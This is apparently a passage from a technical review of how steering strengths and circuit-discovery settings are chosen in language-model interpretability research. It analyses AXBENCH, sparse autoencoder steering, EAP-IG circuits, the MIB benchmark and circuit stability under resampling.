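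A harder test set did not by itself lead to a poor choice of configuration. In one of the molecular tasks, rank transfer was 0.72 although the validation molecules resembled the training ones and the deployment molecules did not. But on the hydrophobic cores, the configurations ranked differently at validation and deployment. Those that did best at deployment were four times as wide as those picked on validation, with about twice the learning rate and less regularisation. The validation pick had an average squared error of 22.92, against 20.58 for the best configuration in the pool, a gap that slightly overstates the regret.

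They also tried to choose configurations without relying on validation, using measures of the trained network such as the curvature of its loss, which some theories link to performance on new data. None helped consistently. Adding one of these measures to the validation score made the choice significantly worse on the hydrophobic cores, where a better method was most needed. Nagarsekar and colleagues limit their conclusions to the small networks and biological data they tested. Nobody knows how often similar reversals occur with probes, though the living-room example suggests that they can.

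A little algebra shows why a larger validation set cannot fix the problem. Let ρ be the correlation, across settings, between true scores on validation-type data and true scores at deployment. Let σ be the standard deviation of the true validation scores across settings, and s the standard error of the noise that separates the settings. Then the correlation between measured validation scores and true deployment scores is

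r = ρ × √(σ² / (σ² + s²)).

More validation examples reduce s, but r can never exceed ρ. Suppose the settings' true accuracies are around 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and their errors have a correlation of 0.75. With 50 labelled examples of the deployment kind, ρ is 1 and s is 0.028, so r is 0.73. An unlimited validation set of another kind would be about as good a guide if ρ were 0.72. If ρ were 0.19, it would be worse than five deployment examples, which give r = 0.32.

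## Choosing the strength of a steering vector

A steering vector is a direction in which an experimenter pushes a model's activations, and the steering factor sets the strength of the push. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) illustrates the effect of this factor with a sparse autoencoder latent that represents hair. Each latent has a direction in activation space that can be used as a steering vector. When the model continues the words "She saw a", a low factor produces text about a woman in the distance dressed in black, with no mention of hair. A well-chosen factor produces text about a girl in the crowd whose hair is a mess, and a high factor makes the model repeat the word "hair" over and over.

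The useful range of steering factors can be narrow. In one example from Wu and colleagues, a model is asked to explain natural selection while being steered with a vector for enjoyable experiences. At a factor of 0.2, it gives an ordinary explanation. At 1.0, it describes evolution through a meadow full of colourful birds, and at 1.2, it writes fluently about a picnic instead of natural selection. Across their 500 concepts, raising the factor steadily made the responses less relevant to the instruction, whichever method produced the vector. In later layers, the concept became more prominent as the factor rose, but in earlier layers it became more prominent and then less so.

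### The AXBENCH protocol

In AXBENCH, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, a language model rates each response from 0 to 2 on three scales: how well it includes the concept (C), how closely it relates to the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

which is 0 if any of the ratings is 0. Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5, and ratings of 1, 1 and 2 give 1.2. Wu and colleagues ask the judge about each scale separately because, given a single combined question, it usually ignored a missing concept. They include fluency because a model could otherwise score well with disconnected fragments about the concept and the instruction.

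Wu and colleagues pick ten instructions for each concept at random from AlpacaEval, a collection of general requests. They keep whichever of the 14 factors has the highest average score on the first five instructions and report its average on the other five.

The steering vector's multiplier is the factor times the largest activation of the concept's direction in a set of example texts. A factor of 1 therefore adds about as much of the concept as the strongest example contains. This puts concepts on a similar scale, but the best factor still differs from concept to concept.

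Later papers disagree about whether AXBENCH chooses a factor for each concept. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) says that AXBENCH applies one value to all latents, and presents its own choice for each latent as a departure from this. But Wu and colleagues state that they select the factor for each method "independently for every concept", and *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the selection the same way. Each choice therefore depends on five responses per factor.

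### How one rating can change the winner

Suppose that a researcher compares a weak and a strong factor on five instructions and gets these ratings for concept, instruction and fluency:

| Instruction | Weak factor: ratings | Score | Strong factor: ratings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 2 | 1.5 | 2, 1, 1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 2 | 1.5 | 2, 1, 1 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0, 2, 2 | 0 | 2, 1, 1 | 1.2 |
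| 4 | 0, 2, 2 | 0 | 2, 0, 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 2 | 1.5 | 2, 0, 1 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.90 | | 0.72 |

The weak factor wins, but if the judge had found the concept slightly too faint in the weak factor's response to instruction 5 and rated it 0 instead of 1, the weak factor's average would have fallen to 0.60 and the strong factor would have won. That one-point change on one scale would have lowered the average by 0.30, which is more than the average score of difference-of-means steering vectors in AXBENCH (0.239).

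Jin and colleagues measured how much such scores vary, using their own steering method on 100 concepts with ten instructions each. Within a concept, response scores had an average standard deviation of 0.427, so an average over five responses has a standard error of 0.427/√5 = 0.19. The 100 concept averages had a standard deviation of 0.241, but part of that is noise, because an average of ten responses has a standard error of 0.135. Removing this noise leaves a standard deviation of √(0.241² − 0.135²) = 0.20 for real differences between concepts. The noise in a five-response average is thus about as large as the real spread between concepts.

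### What the five held-out instructions repair

Wu and colleagues chose the factor on one set of instructions and reported scores on another, so the choice did not inflate the scores. Without this split, the inflation would be serious. If all 14 factors were equally good, with the noise that Jin and colleagues measured and a correlation of 0.75 between factors, the winner's average would be too high by 1.70 × 0.19 × 0.5 = 0.16. That is almost as large as the average score of sparse autoencoders in the whole benchmark, 0.165.

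Averaging over 500 concepts makes the final number precise. The five-response average for a concept has a standard deviation of about √(0.20² + 0.19²) = 0.28, so the mean of 500 such averages has a standard error of 0.012.

But averaging over concepts does not remove regret, because a poor factor can only lower a concept's expected score, so the losses don't cancel out. Suppose that one factor gives a usable response, worth 1.2, on 20% of instructions, a second factor does so on 10%, and every other response scores 0. Their true averages are 0.24 and 0.12. If the researcher tests both factors on five instructions, with independent results and ties broken at random, they pick the worse factor 34% of the time, and the expected score falls from 0.24 to 0.20. In 19% of cases neither factor produces a usable response, so the researcher chooses at random.

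Prompting, in which the experimenter asks the model in words to include the concept, has no factor to tune, so it loses no performance to a poorly chosen one. The same is true of LoRA, a common fine-tuning technique, as AXBENCH evaluates it. The benchmark therefore compares these methods with others whose factor has to be tuned on five examples.

Regret, the score lost by choosing a worse steering factor, matters more when the gap between methods is small. On Gemma-2-2B, the smaller of the two models, prompting scored 0.698 at layer 10 and difference-of-means vectors scored 0.297, a gap too large for any plausible regret to explain. ReFT-r1, a method from the same paper that learns its vector from examples, scored 0.633 against LoRA's 0.637. If the errors of two closely matched factors have a correlation of 0.5, choosing between them could lose up to about 0.03 on average, and choosing among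 14 factors could lose more. Better tuning could therefore reverse the order of ReFT-r1 and LoRA, and regret may explain some of the 0.065 gap between ReFT-r1 and prompting.

Wu and colleagues could estimate a limit on this loss without generating new responses by averaging the drop from the selected factor's validation score to its held-out score across their 500 concepts. An average over that many concepts would be precise.

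The split also doesn't prevent leakage from tuning the other settings. Wu and colleagues tuned the learning rates, training lengths and similar settings of the trained methods on ten concepts that also appear among the 500, so this leak affects at most 2% of the concepts. A bigger concern is that they tuned most of the representation-based methods on concept detection, because tuning on steering would have taken too much computing power. Detection performance is a poor guide to steering performance. Linear probes had an average AUC of 0.940 for detection but a steering score of only 0.098, so settings chosen for detection may have lowered some methods' steering scores.

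### Choosing on more instructions

Jørgensen and Hansen test 20 strengths, from 100 to 575, on 20 instructions for each pair of a latent and a label. They set the latent's activation to the chosen strength, whereas AXBENCH adds a multiple of the latent's direction. They repeat four-fold cross-validation ten times, each time choosing the strength on 15 instructions and scoring it on the other five. For prompting, they average over all 20 instructions.

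In the example where one factor gives usable responses on 20% of instructions and the other on 10%, choosing on 15 instructions instead of five lowers the chance of picking the worse factor from 34% to 22% and raises the expected score from 0.20 to 0.21. This is a modest improvement for a sweep that needs 400 graded responses per latent, compared with 140 per concept in AXBENCH.

Their steering scores were much higher than those of Wu and colleagues. On several of the topics they tested, sparse autoencoders did about as well as LoRA had in AXBENCH, though still worse than prompting. The better choice of strength is probably not the main reason. They also replaced the labels that a language model had written for each latent with tags that users had attached to Stack Exchange posts, and they kept only latents that matched a tag well. In a control, 100 random latents with the original labels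 scored close to those in AXBENCH. Prompting also improved with the new labels, possibly because they were simpler for the model to follow.

They checked their other choices on separate data. They tuned the thresholds for matching latents to tags on one layer and seven forums, and held out a second layer and four other forums to check the result.

### One strength for every concept

Jin and colleagues avoid choosing a separate steering strength for each concept. They train a small network that takes the model's activations and a description of the concept and calculates which way to push each token. The push takes three steps, and the network recalculates the direction at each one. The flow time, T, serves as the steering factor. During training they draw T at random between 0.5 and 2 so that the network learns to work at different strengths. For the main results they use T = 2 for every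 concept.

The method scored 1.015 on Gemma-2-2B for 100 concepts that the network had not seen in training, compared with 0.762 for prompting. On Gemma-2-9B, it scored 1.113 and prompting scored 1.091. Neither method tunes anything for individual concepts, so regret does not distort the comparison.

The result on the larger model is effectively a tie, because the lead of 0.022 is smaller than the standard error of a 100-concept average, which was about 0.024 on the smaller model. The prompting scores also come from earlier papers. Wu and colleagues had not published their list of unseen concepts, so Jin and colleagues drew their own. Jin and colleagues also allowed responses of up to 256 tokens, twice the limit in AXBENCH, which gives a model more room to mention the concept.

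Their check on the choice of concepts is more reassuring. They scored 500 unseen concepts and divided them into five groups of 100, whose average scores ranged only from 0.994 to 1.023. These differences were no larger than chance would produce.

Using the same strength for all concepts works well only if a method tolerates a wide range of strengths. Jin and colleagues found that difference-of-means vectors and ReFT-r1 collapsed at high factors, while their own method degraded more gradually, but at T = 4 its average fluency on the smaller model was still only 0.85 out of 2. If a method has a narrow useful range, a shared strength avoids the noise of choosing one for each concept but systematically lowers performance on every concept whose best strength is different.

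### Learning the strength in training

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, train the factor and the direction together to raise the probability of example responses that contain the concept. This joint training can be unstable, because changing either one changes the effect of the other.

Bao and colleagues conclude that the two learning rates should vary inversely as the number of activations per token, n, grows. They make the direction's learning rate proportional to 1/√n, and both the factor's learning rate and its initial value proportional to √n.

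They compared this with vectors trained at randomly sampled factors, for which the experimenter picks the best factor afterwards. The table gives the overall AXBENCH scores under two training objectives. The first rewards responses with the concept, and the second also penalises responses without it.

| Model | Objective | Factor picked afterwards | Factor learned | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
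| Gemma-2-2B | Responses with the concept | 0.663 | 0.736 | 0.698 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Responses with the concept | 0.788 | 0.821 | 1.075 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Responses with the concept | 0.798 | 0.919 | 1.060 |
| Gemma-2-2B | With against without | 0.756 | 0.769 | 0.698 |
| Gemma-2-9B | With against without | 0.892 | 0.886 | 1.075 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | With against without | 0.947 | 0.982 | 1.060 |

Learning the factor helped in five of the six comparisons, by 0.013 to 0.121. These gains don't cleanly measure regret, because training the factor also changes the direction the model learns. Also, the scores for picked factors on the two Gemma models come from an earlier paper.

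A learned factor still needs tuning. Bao and colleagues found that the results depend heavily on the factor's starting value and learning rate, which they set by a grid search on three concepts. An experimenter has to do this search only once for each layer of a model and can reuse the settings for every later vector. But three concepts give a noisy ranking, and a setting that suits them may not suit the rest. The training examples also show only responses that include the concept well, so the factor can't learn from them how much relevance or fluency to give up, a tradeoff that AXBENCH's harmonic mean does measure.

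The same study also tested adding a vector to only a few prompt tokens. Bao and colleagues chose the tokens by comparing each option's highest score in the search grid on ten concepts. Those highest scores are biased upward, but the final evaluation used 500 concepts on the Gemma models and 100 on Qwen. With the second objective, the prompt-only vector scored 0.803, 0.905 and 1.102 on the three models, beating prompting on the smallest and the largest.

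### Comparing whole strength curves

When steering methods are compared at a single strength, the result depends on how the researcher chose that strength. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead plots each method's results over its full range of strengths. Their SteerScope suite covers 23 methods on two Gemma models. At each strength, it measures how clearly the concept appears and how much the model gets worse in other areas, such as mathematics, general knowledge, truthfulness and refusing harmful requests. They scale eleven of these losses, each to its possible range, and average them.

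A method is clearly better than prompting if some point on its curve shows the concept more strongly with no more damage. No activation steering method achieved this on either model. A-PSR, which learns how strongly to steer each token, expressed the concept most strongly in the main comparison. On Gemma-2-9B it raised the concept rating by 1.30 points out of 2, more than prompting did, but it also caused an average loss of 0.12 on the combined scale.

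The curves avoid choosing a strength on five responses, since every point averages over many concepts. But each point applies the same strength to all concepts, so a method whose best strength differs between concepts will look worse than it would with good tuning for each one. The curves also average all kinds of damage with equal weight, and the ranking of methods differs between the individual measures.

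Yang and colleagues needed one fixed strength per method for their tests of other languages and smaller training sets. They chose the strength with the highest overall score on the full evaluation set, and acknowledge that this makes the results slightly optimistic. The effect should be very small, because with 500 concepts and a standard error of about 0.012, the highest score among 15 equally good strengths would be too high by at most 0.02 on average. SFT, a fine-tuning baseline that they ran on only 20 concepts, has no strength to choose.

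At the chosen strengths, a single overall score can hide losses in relevance and fluency. On English instructions with Gemma-2-2B, the method by Jin and colleagues raised the concept rating by 1.06 points and lowered the relevance rating by 0.67, while prompting raised concept by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11. Difference-of-means vectors raised the concept rating by 0.31 and lowered relevance and fluency by about 0.26 each.

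### Which results about sparse autoencoders depend on the factor

Wu and colleagues concluded that sparse autoencoders steer worse than simple baselines. Arad and colleagues replied that their benchmark had used the wrong latents. Many latents respond to a concept in the text but have little effect on the model's output. To find useful latents, Arad and colleagues amplify a latent while the model reads the neutral words "In my experience," and measure how much more likely the latent's associated words become. They call this the output score and discard latents that score low.

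| Method on Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Sparse autoencoder, all latents, Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Sparse autoencoder, output score of at least 0.1, Arad and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference of means, Wu and colleagues | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| LoRA, Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |

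Arad and colleagues report that choosing the right latents improves steering two to three times, but that figure compares their filtered scores with the scores in AXBENCH. Compared with their own unfiltered scores, filtering improved the result 1.9 times at layer 20 and 1.2 times at layer 31. At layer 31, three-quarters of the total improvement was there before they discarded any latents, so that part must come from some other difference between the two experiments, possibly how they chose the steering factor or how they applied the vector.

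In their experiments outside AXBENCH, they chose each latent's factor without a judge. They generated 50 texts per factor, counted the words associated with the latent, and divided the count by a measure of how unnatural the text was. They ruled out any factor that produced more than three such words per text on average, because those texts tended to be repetitive. This rule uses ten times as many texts as a choice in AXBENCH, but it rewards particular words rather than the concept.

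The filtered average covers only the concepts whose latents passed the filter, while the scores for LoRA and prompting cover all 500. Bao and colleagues repeat the filtered average, 0.546, in a table next to methods they scored on every concept.

The finding that prompting beats sparse autoencoders does not depend on the steering factor. It holds in AXBENCH, in both replies and in the SteerScope curves. The ranking of sparse autoencoders against difference-of-means vectors is much less certain. At layer 31, Arad and colleagues measured 0.387 for unfiltered latents and Wu and colleagues measured 0.158 for difference of means, but nobody reran difference of means under the conditions Arad and colleagues used.

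The comparison between adding a latent's direction and fixing its activation at a set value may also depend on the strengths tried. Wu and colleagues found that fixing the activation scored about half as high as adding the direction (0.088 versus 0.165). They tried strengths from 0.4 to 100 times the latent's largest activation. Jørgensen and Hansen fixed activations at values between 100 and 575 and came close to LoRA, although with different latents and labels.

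Choosing a separate strength for each concept may also matter more for sparse autoencoders than for other methods. Yang and colleagues used one strength for all concepts and found that sparse autoencoders improved the overall score on Gemma-2-2B by less than 0.1 over the unsteered model. Wu and colleagues chose a strength for each concept and reported a score of 0.151 at the same layer. The two studies used different sets of concepts and measured improvement differently, so the comparison is only suggestive. Scoring the same latents with both ways of choosing the strength would separate the effect of the strength from the effect of the latents.

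## Choosing the settings of circuit-finding methods

A steering vector has one main setting to tune, but finding a circuit requires deciding whether to keep or discard each edge in a model. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that circuit researchers often use as a test case, has 32,491 edges. Researchers choose a few settings, such as a scoring rule and a threshold, and the method then uses the examples to decide which edges to keep. Noise in the examples can therefore change the circuit itself as well as its measured faithfulness.

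### How edge scores become a circuit

An edge carries the output of one component to the input of a later one. The components are usually attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. The exact way to measure an edge's importance is to replace its signal with the signal from a different input, called the counterfactual input, and record how much the gap m between the two competing answers changes. This takes a separate run of the model for every edge, so most researchers use an approximation called edge attribution patching (EAP):

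score(u → v) = (a_u − a′_u) · ∂m/∂a_v.

Here a_u is the output of component u on the normal input, a′_u is its output on the counterfactual input, and the gradient ∂m/∂a_v measures how quickly m changes with the input of component v. Scoring all edges on one example takes two forward passes and one backward pass. A more accurate variant, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs, and Mueller and colleagues use five points.

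The researcher averages each edge's scores over the examples, ranks the edges and builds the circuit from the ranking. Ranking by signed score favours edges that help the model give the right answer, while ranking by absolute score also includes edges that work against it. The simplest method is to take the top n edges, but these may not connect the input to the output. A greedy rule avoids this by starting at the output and repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that connects to the circuit so far.

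The choice of method can greatly affect how much of a model's accuracy a circuit recovers. Makou and colleagues used ACDC, which starts from the full network and removes an edge whenever doing so changes the output probabilities by less than a threshold τ. On their copying task, in models with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC circuits recovered 79% to 99% of the model's accuracy. EAP-IG circuits of the same size recovered 2% to 15%, possibly because the top-ranked edges did not form connected paths. However, EAP-IG was the best method on average in MIB, a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues.

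### The splits and scores of the benchmark

The sizes of MIB's training, validation and test sets differ widely between tasks:

| Task | Training | Validation | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion ("Mary and John") | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Multiple choice, colours of objects | 110 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Addition | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Subtraction | 17,400 | 2,484 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
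| School science questions, easy | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 | 1,188 |
| School science questions, hard | 1,119 | 299 | 586 | 586 |

The multiple-choice task has only 260 questions in total. If individual examples varied equally in both tasks, its validation scores would be about 14 times as noisy as those for name completion. But the 10,000 name-completion examples are less informative than 10,000 independent examples would be, because Mueller and colleagues generated them from sentence templates. Each split has its own templates, names and objects, and dividing the 43 templates evenly would leave about 11 for validation.

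The benchmark's area score comes in two versions, where f is faithfulness and k is the share of edges kept:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk,

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk.

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for methods that find the edges most helpful to the task. A circuit's faithfulness, f, can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out edges that work against the right answer. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is 0 when the circuits behave exactly like the full model at every size. Mueller and colleagues rank edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD.

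Integrating over circuit sizes removes the risk of picking a size that scored well by luck, but it weights the sizes very unequally. Mueller and colleagues approximate the integral by connecting the ten measured points with straight lines. This gives the full network a weight of 0.25, the circuit with half the edges 0.40 and the one with a fifth of them 0.20. The four circuits with 1% of the edges or fewer have a combined weight of 0.014. Random circuits recover almost nothing until they contain the whole network, and their CPR is about 0.25, which matches the full network's weight. The method with the best benchmark score may therefore not be the best one for finding a circuit small enough to study by hand.

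### Choosing where a causal variable is stored

MIB's second track is about finding where a model stores a causal variable, which is Mueller and colleagues' term for an intermediate quantity such as the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. To test a location, they replace the relevant part of the activations with activations from another question. The score is the percentage of replacements that produce the predicted answer.

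For most tasks, they selected a few token positions by hand (two for multiple choice) and tried them at every layer. At each layer they kept the position with the highest score, then reported the best layer's score and the average over all layers. For Llama-3.1-8B on multiple choice, the best-layer score is the highest of 64 combinations of layer and position. That score is optimistic if the same questions were used both to choose the combination and to score it. The test set has 50 questions, and they dropped those that the model answered wrongly.

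On this model, the best-layer scores for the answer-position variable were 91% for a method trained to find it, 74% for principal components and 73% for the raw activations. With 50 questions, each score has a standard error of about 6 points, so only the trained method's lead is clear. Averaging over layers avoids picking a layer but still involves choosing a token position. The public leaderboard also averages over token positions, which removes the selection but rewards methods that work in many places. Replacing the whole activation vector in Gemma-2 moved the answer itself correctly 100% of the time at the best layer, but only 61% on average.

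### Bootstrapping the edge scores

The 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop used MIB for a shared task, in which teams compete on the same data. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods. One team studied how reliable edge scores are by computing EAP-IG scores on ten samples of the training data (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*). They ignored edges with average scores within a millionth of zero. In GPT-2 small on name completion, 9.1% of edges had a positive score in some samples and a negative one in others. The share was 6.5% in the half-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 on multiple choice.

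Edges whose scores change sign between samples mostly have weak average effects. If an edge's score is normally distributed across samples, with a mean r standard deviations above zero, the chance that ten samples include both signs is 1 − Φ(r)¹⁰ − Φ(−r)¹⁰, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This chance is 82% for r = 1, 21% for r = 2 and 1% for r = 3.

To remove unstable edges, Nikankin and colleagues filter them before building the circuit:

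1. Draw N examples with replacement from the N training examples, and repeat this τ = 10 times.
2. Score every edge on each of the ten resampled sets.
3. For each edge, calculate the average μ and the standard deviation σ of its ten scores.
4. Keep the edge only if the interval μ ± 1.96 σ/√τ lies entirely beyond a fixed threshold, on the same side of zero as μ.

Dividing by √τ makes the interval too narrow. Each of the ten scores is an average over N examples, so σ already estimates the standard error of the edge's score. Dividing by √10 would be correct if the scores came from ten new datasets, which together would contain ten times as much information. But the resampled sets all reuse the same N examples, so drawing more of them brings μ closer to the score on those examples, not to the true score.

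The published interval should be about 3.2 times as wide. Assuming the edge scores are roughly normal, its nominal 95% interval contains the true score only about 43% of the time. If the threshold is close to zero, about 57% of the edges with no true effect pass the filter instead of 5%. An edge whose average is one standard deviation from zero also passes, although its score would probably change sign within ten samples.

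With this formula, the number of resamples also implicitly sets the threshold for keeping an edge. An edge passes if its average is more than 0.88 standard deviations from zero with five resamples, 0.62 with ten and 0.51 with 15. Nikankin and colleagues compared five, ten and 15 resamples on validation data and chose ten. On multiple choice with Qwen-2.5, CPR fell from 1.39 with five resamples to 1.25 with ten and 1.08 with 15. This decline could come from the looser filter or from noise, since there were only 50 validation questions.

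The filter can still be useful as a rule of thumb, since it should be judged by the faithfulness of the resulting circuits. On validation data it raised CPR in all six combinations of model and task, but it made CMD worse in four of them. For Qwen-2.5 on name completion, CMD rose from 0.025 to 0.285. Nikankin and colleagues did not test an interval of the correct width, which would discard more edges.

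### Validation rankings against test rankings

The team developed two other techniques. One reserves a minimum share of the circuit for edges with positive scores. The other replaces the greedy rule with integer linear programming, an optimisation method that finds the connected set of edges with the highest total score. They compared combinations of the three techniques on the validation sets, chose one for each metric, and compared it with the greedy baseline on the public test sets. They chose linear programming with the bootstrap filter for CPR, and linear programming with the minimum share of positive edges for CMD.

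The table shows how much better the chosen combination scored than the baseline. A positive number means an improvement for both metrics.

| Model and task | Validation set | CPR gain, validation | CPR gain, test | CMD gain, validation | CMD gain, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, name completion | 10,000 | 0.247 | 0.016 | 0.0041 | 0.0014 |
| Qwen-2.5, name completion | 10,000 | 0.334 | 0.243 | 0.0012 | 0.0004 |
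| Gemma-2, name completion | 10,000 | 0 | −0.164 | −0.0026 | −0.0102 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 50 | 0.109 | 0.031 | 0.0055 | 0.0026 |
| Gemma-2, multiple choice | 50 | 0.104 | 0.038 | 0.0187 | −0.0027 |
| Gemma-2, easy science questions | 570 | 0.088 | −0.019 | −0.0060 | 0.0007 |
| Average | | 0.147 | 0.024 | 0.0035 | −0.0013 |

The two methods ranked in the same order on validation and test data in eight of the 12 comparisons. The order reversed in three, and in the remaining one the methods had tied on validation data. For example, on the science questions with Gemma-2, the chosen method had a CPR of 2.010 against 1.922 on validation data, but 1.892 against 1.910 on test data. The chosen methods beat the baseline in eight of the 12 test comparisons. Even if the comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce at least eight wins 19% of the time.

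The size of the gains changed more than the rankings did. The test result was less favourable than the validation result in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and the average CPR gain on the test set was a sixth of its validation value. Some shrinkage is normal for the best setting in a sweep. But the largest drop was on name completion with GPT-2 small, where the validation set has 10,000 examples and sampling noise should be tiny, so the different sentence templates in the test set are a more likely cause.

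The gains from choosing a minimum share of positive edges for each task also disappeared. Nikankin and colleagues tried nine values, but many gave identical circuit scores. The best value improved on linear programming alone in only two of the six cases, both with Gemma-2, and in both the chosen method did worse than the baseline on test data. They say they chose the combinations that beat the baseline most widely. By that rule, the bootstrap filter alone should have been chosen for CPR, since it beat the baseline on all six validation sets and the chosen combination did so on five.

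Differences between baselines can be much larger than any of these gains. On name completion with Gemma-2, Nikankin and colleagues' greedy baseline had a CPR of 5.62 on the public test set. Mueller and colleagues, who took the top-ranked edges without the greedy rule, had reported 3.20 for EAP-IG on the same test set. The two implementations may also differ in other ways.

The private test scores are harder to compare. Arad and colleagues present the entries' private scores next to baseline scores that match the public results from the original benchmark. The benchmark paper also gives private baseline scores, and against those the entry's advantage on name completion mostly disappears:

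| Model | Entry, private test | EAP-IG, private test | EAP-IG, public test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.89 | 1.89 | 1.85 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 1.71 | 1.73 | 1.63 |
| Gemma-2 | 3.01 | 3.03 | 3.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.39 | 2.04 | 2.08 |

The entry combined all three techniques, and Arad and colleagues single out its CMD scores as especially strong. But on multiple choice with Llama-3.1-8B, a model the team had not tuned its methods on, the entry's CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG.

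Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), a rival team, did a much larger search in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*. They started from EAP-IG scores and refined them by training a mask over the edges. They tuned ten hyperparameters on the validation set, using a search algorithm that tests only some of the 17,496 possible combinations. The validation set for multiple choice had 50 questions. On the public test set, the tuned method raised CPR from 1.85 to 2.22 on name completion with GPT-2 small but lowered it from 1.16 to 0.99 on multiple choice. On the private set, the multiple-choice score was 1.16, about the same as the baseline's 1.15.

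Their best entry needed less tuning. It averages the edge scores of this method and three versions of EAP, with equal weights. Its average CPR on the private test was 1.83, compared with 1.59 for the baseline. Mondorf and colleagues write that the results of their first two entries motivated this third one, so the test data may have influenced its design. They also say they could not exactly reproduce the public baseline scores. The small test sets add noise too. On multiple choice, their first two entries tied at 0.99 on the public questions but scored 1.16 and 0.79 on the private ones.

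### How much a circuit changes when the data are resampled

The shared task measured how well circuits perform, but circuits with different edges can perform equally well. In a variance analysis first released in October 2025, Méloux and colleagues measured how much a circuit's edges change when the dataset is resampled. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: name completion, subject-verb agreement, and completing a date with a later year. They drew 100 bootstrap resamples of each dataset, ran the full EAP-IG pipeline on each, and compared the resulting circuits in pairs.

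The Jaccard index of two circuits is the number of edges that both contain divided by the number that at least one contains. It averaged 0.561 for bootstrap resamples. Two equal-sized circuits with this index share about 72% of their edges.

| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
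| Later year | – | 0.42 | 0.33 |

Méloux and colleagues traced the instability to the scores of individual edges. In GPT-2 small, they calculated the exact effect of each edge for each input, and the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the average effect. With EAP's gradient approximation, it was often larger than the average.

They suggest reporting a circuit as stable only if its average Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap resamples is above 0.8, a threshold they call tentative. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.8 share about 89% of their edges. In the table, only GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement passes the threshold.

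A fixed Jaccard threshold is stricter for small circuits. Two six-edge circuits that differ in one edge have a Jaccard index of 5/7, or 0.71, and equal-sized circuits with nine edges or fewer must be identical to exceed 0.8. In one set of results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the name-completion circuits had 3 to 12 edges. They gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of examples, so even a perfectly stable one would explain little.

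Circuits were more stable across new data from the same generators (average Jaccard index 0.790) than across bootstrap resamples. Paraphrased prompts gave 0.799. Méloux and colleagues conclude that the general mechanism may be more robust than individual edges. But a fresh sample should change the scores about as much as a bootstrap resample of the same size, so the difference may come from some other part of the set-up, such as the number of examples in each dataset.

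Changing the method instead of the data could produce almost entirely different circuits. On the later-year task, seven configurations run on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct produced circuits whose Jaccard index with a median circuit was as low as 0.086. Six of the seven circuits nevertheless disagreed with the full model on a similar share of examples, 19% or 20%. Among 330 GPT-2 small circuits pooled from many combinations of resampling and method, only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and only seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

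### Better edge scores and different templates

Two papers from June 2026 look for the causes of this instability. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, attribute part of it to the way EAP-IG weights its gradients. EAP-IG moves the input from the counterfactual to the normal one in K equal steps. If g_k is the gradient at step k and a_k the edge's activation, its score is

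(1/K) (a_K − a_0) Σ g_k.

This assumes that the activation changes by the same amount at every step. Their method, CEAP, uses the actual change:

Σ g_k (a_{k+1} − a_k).

Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 during the first of five steps, while the gradient is 2, and then stays at 1 while the gradient is 0. This edge changes the answer gap by 2. CEAP gives the edge a score of 2, and EAP-IG gives it (1/5) × 1 × 2 = 0.4.

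One stability test used four samples of 1,000 examples, drawn from about 10,000 for each task, and compared the four resulting circuits in pairs. It covered four models and three tasks, one sentence template at a time. CEAP circuits overlapped with each other at least as much as EAP-IG circuits did, and were about equally faithful. Some of the instability under resampling therefore comes from the scoring formula, and researchers can reduce it without collecting more data.

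The circuit found can also depend on how the prompts are phrased. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts for one task, written in several templates, and found a separate circuit for each prompt. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. Circuits depended on the template in a similar way for the other two tasks and for Pythia-160M, another small model. Wu and colleagues argue that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task because people can phrase a task in countless ways.

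This seems to conflict with the high overlap that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrased prompts. But they averaged scores over a whole dataset before building each circuit, and they did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts. An average over several templates can be stable even if the model processes each template differently.

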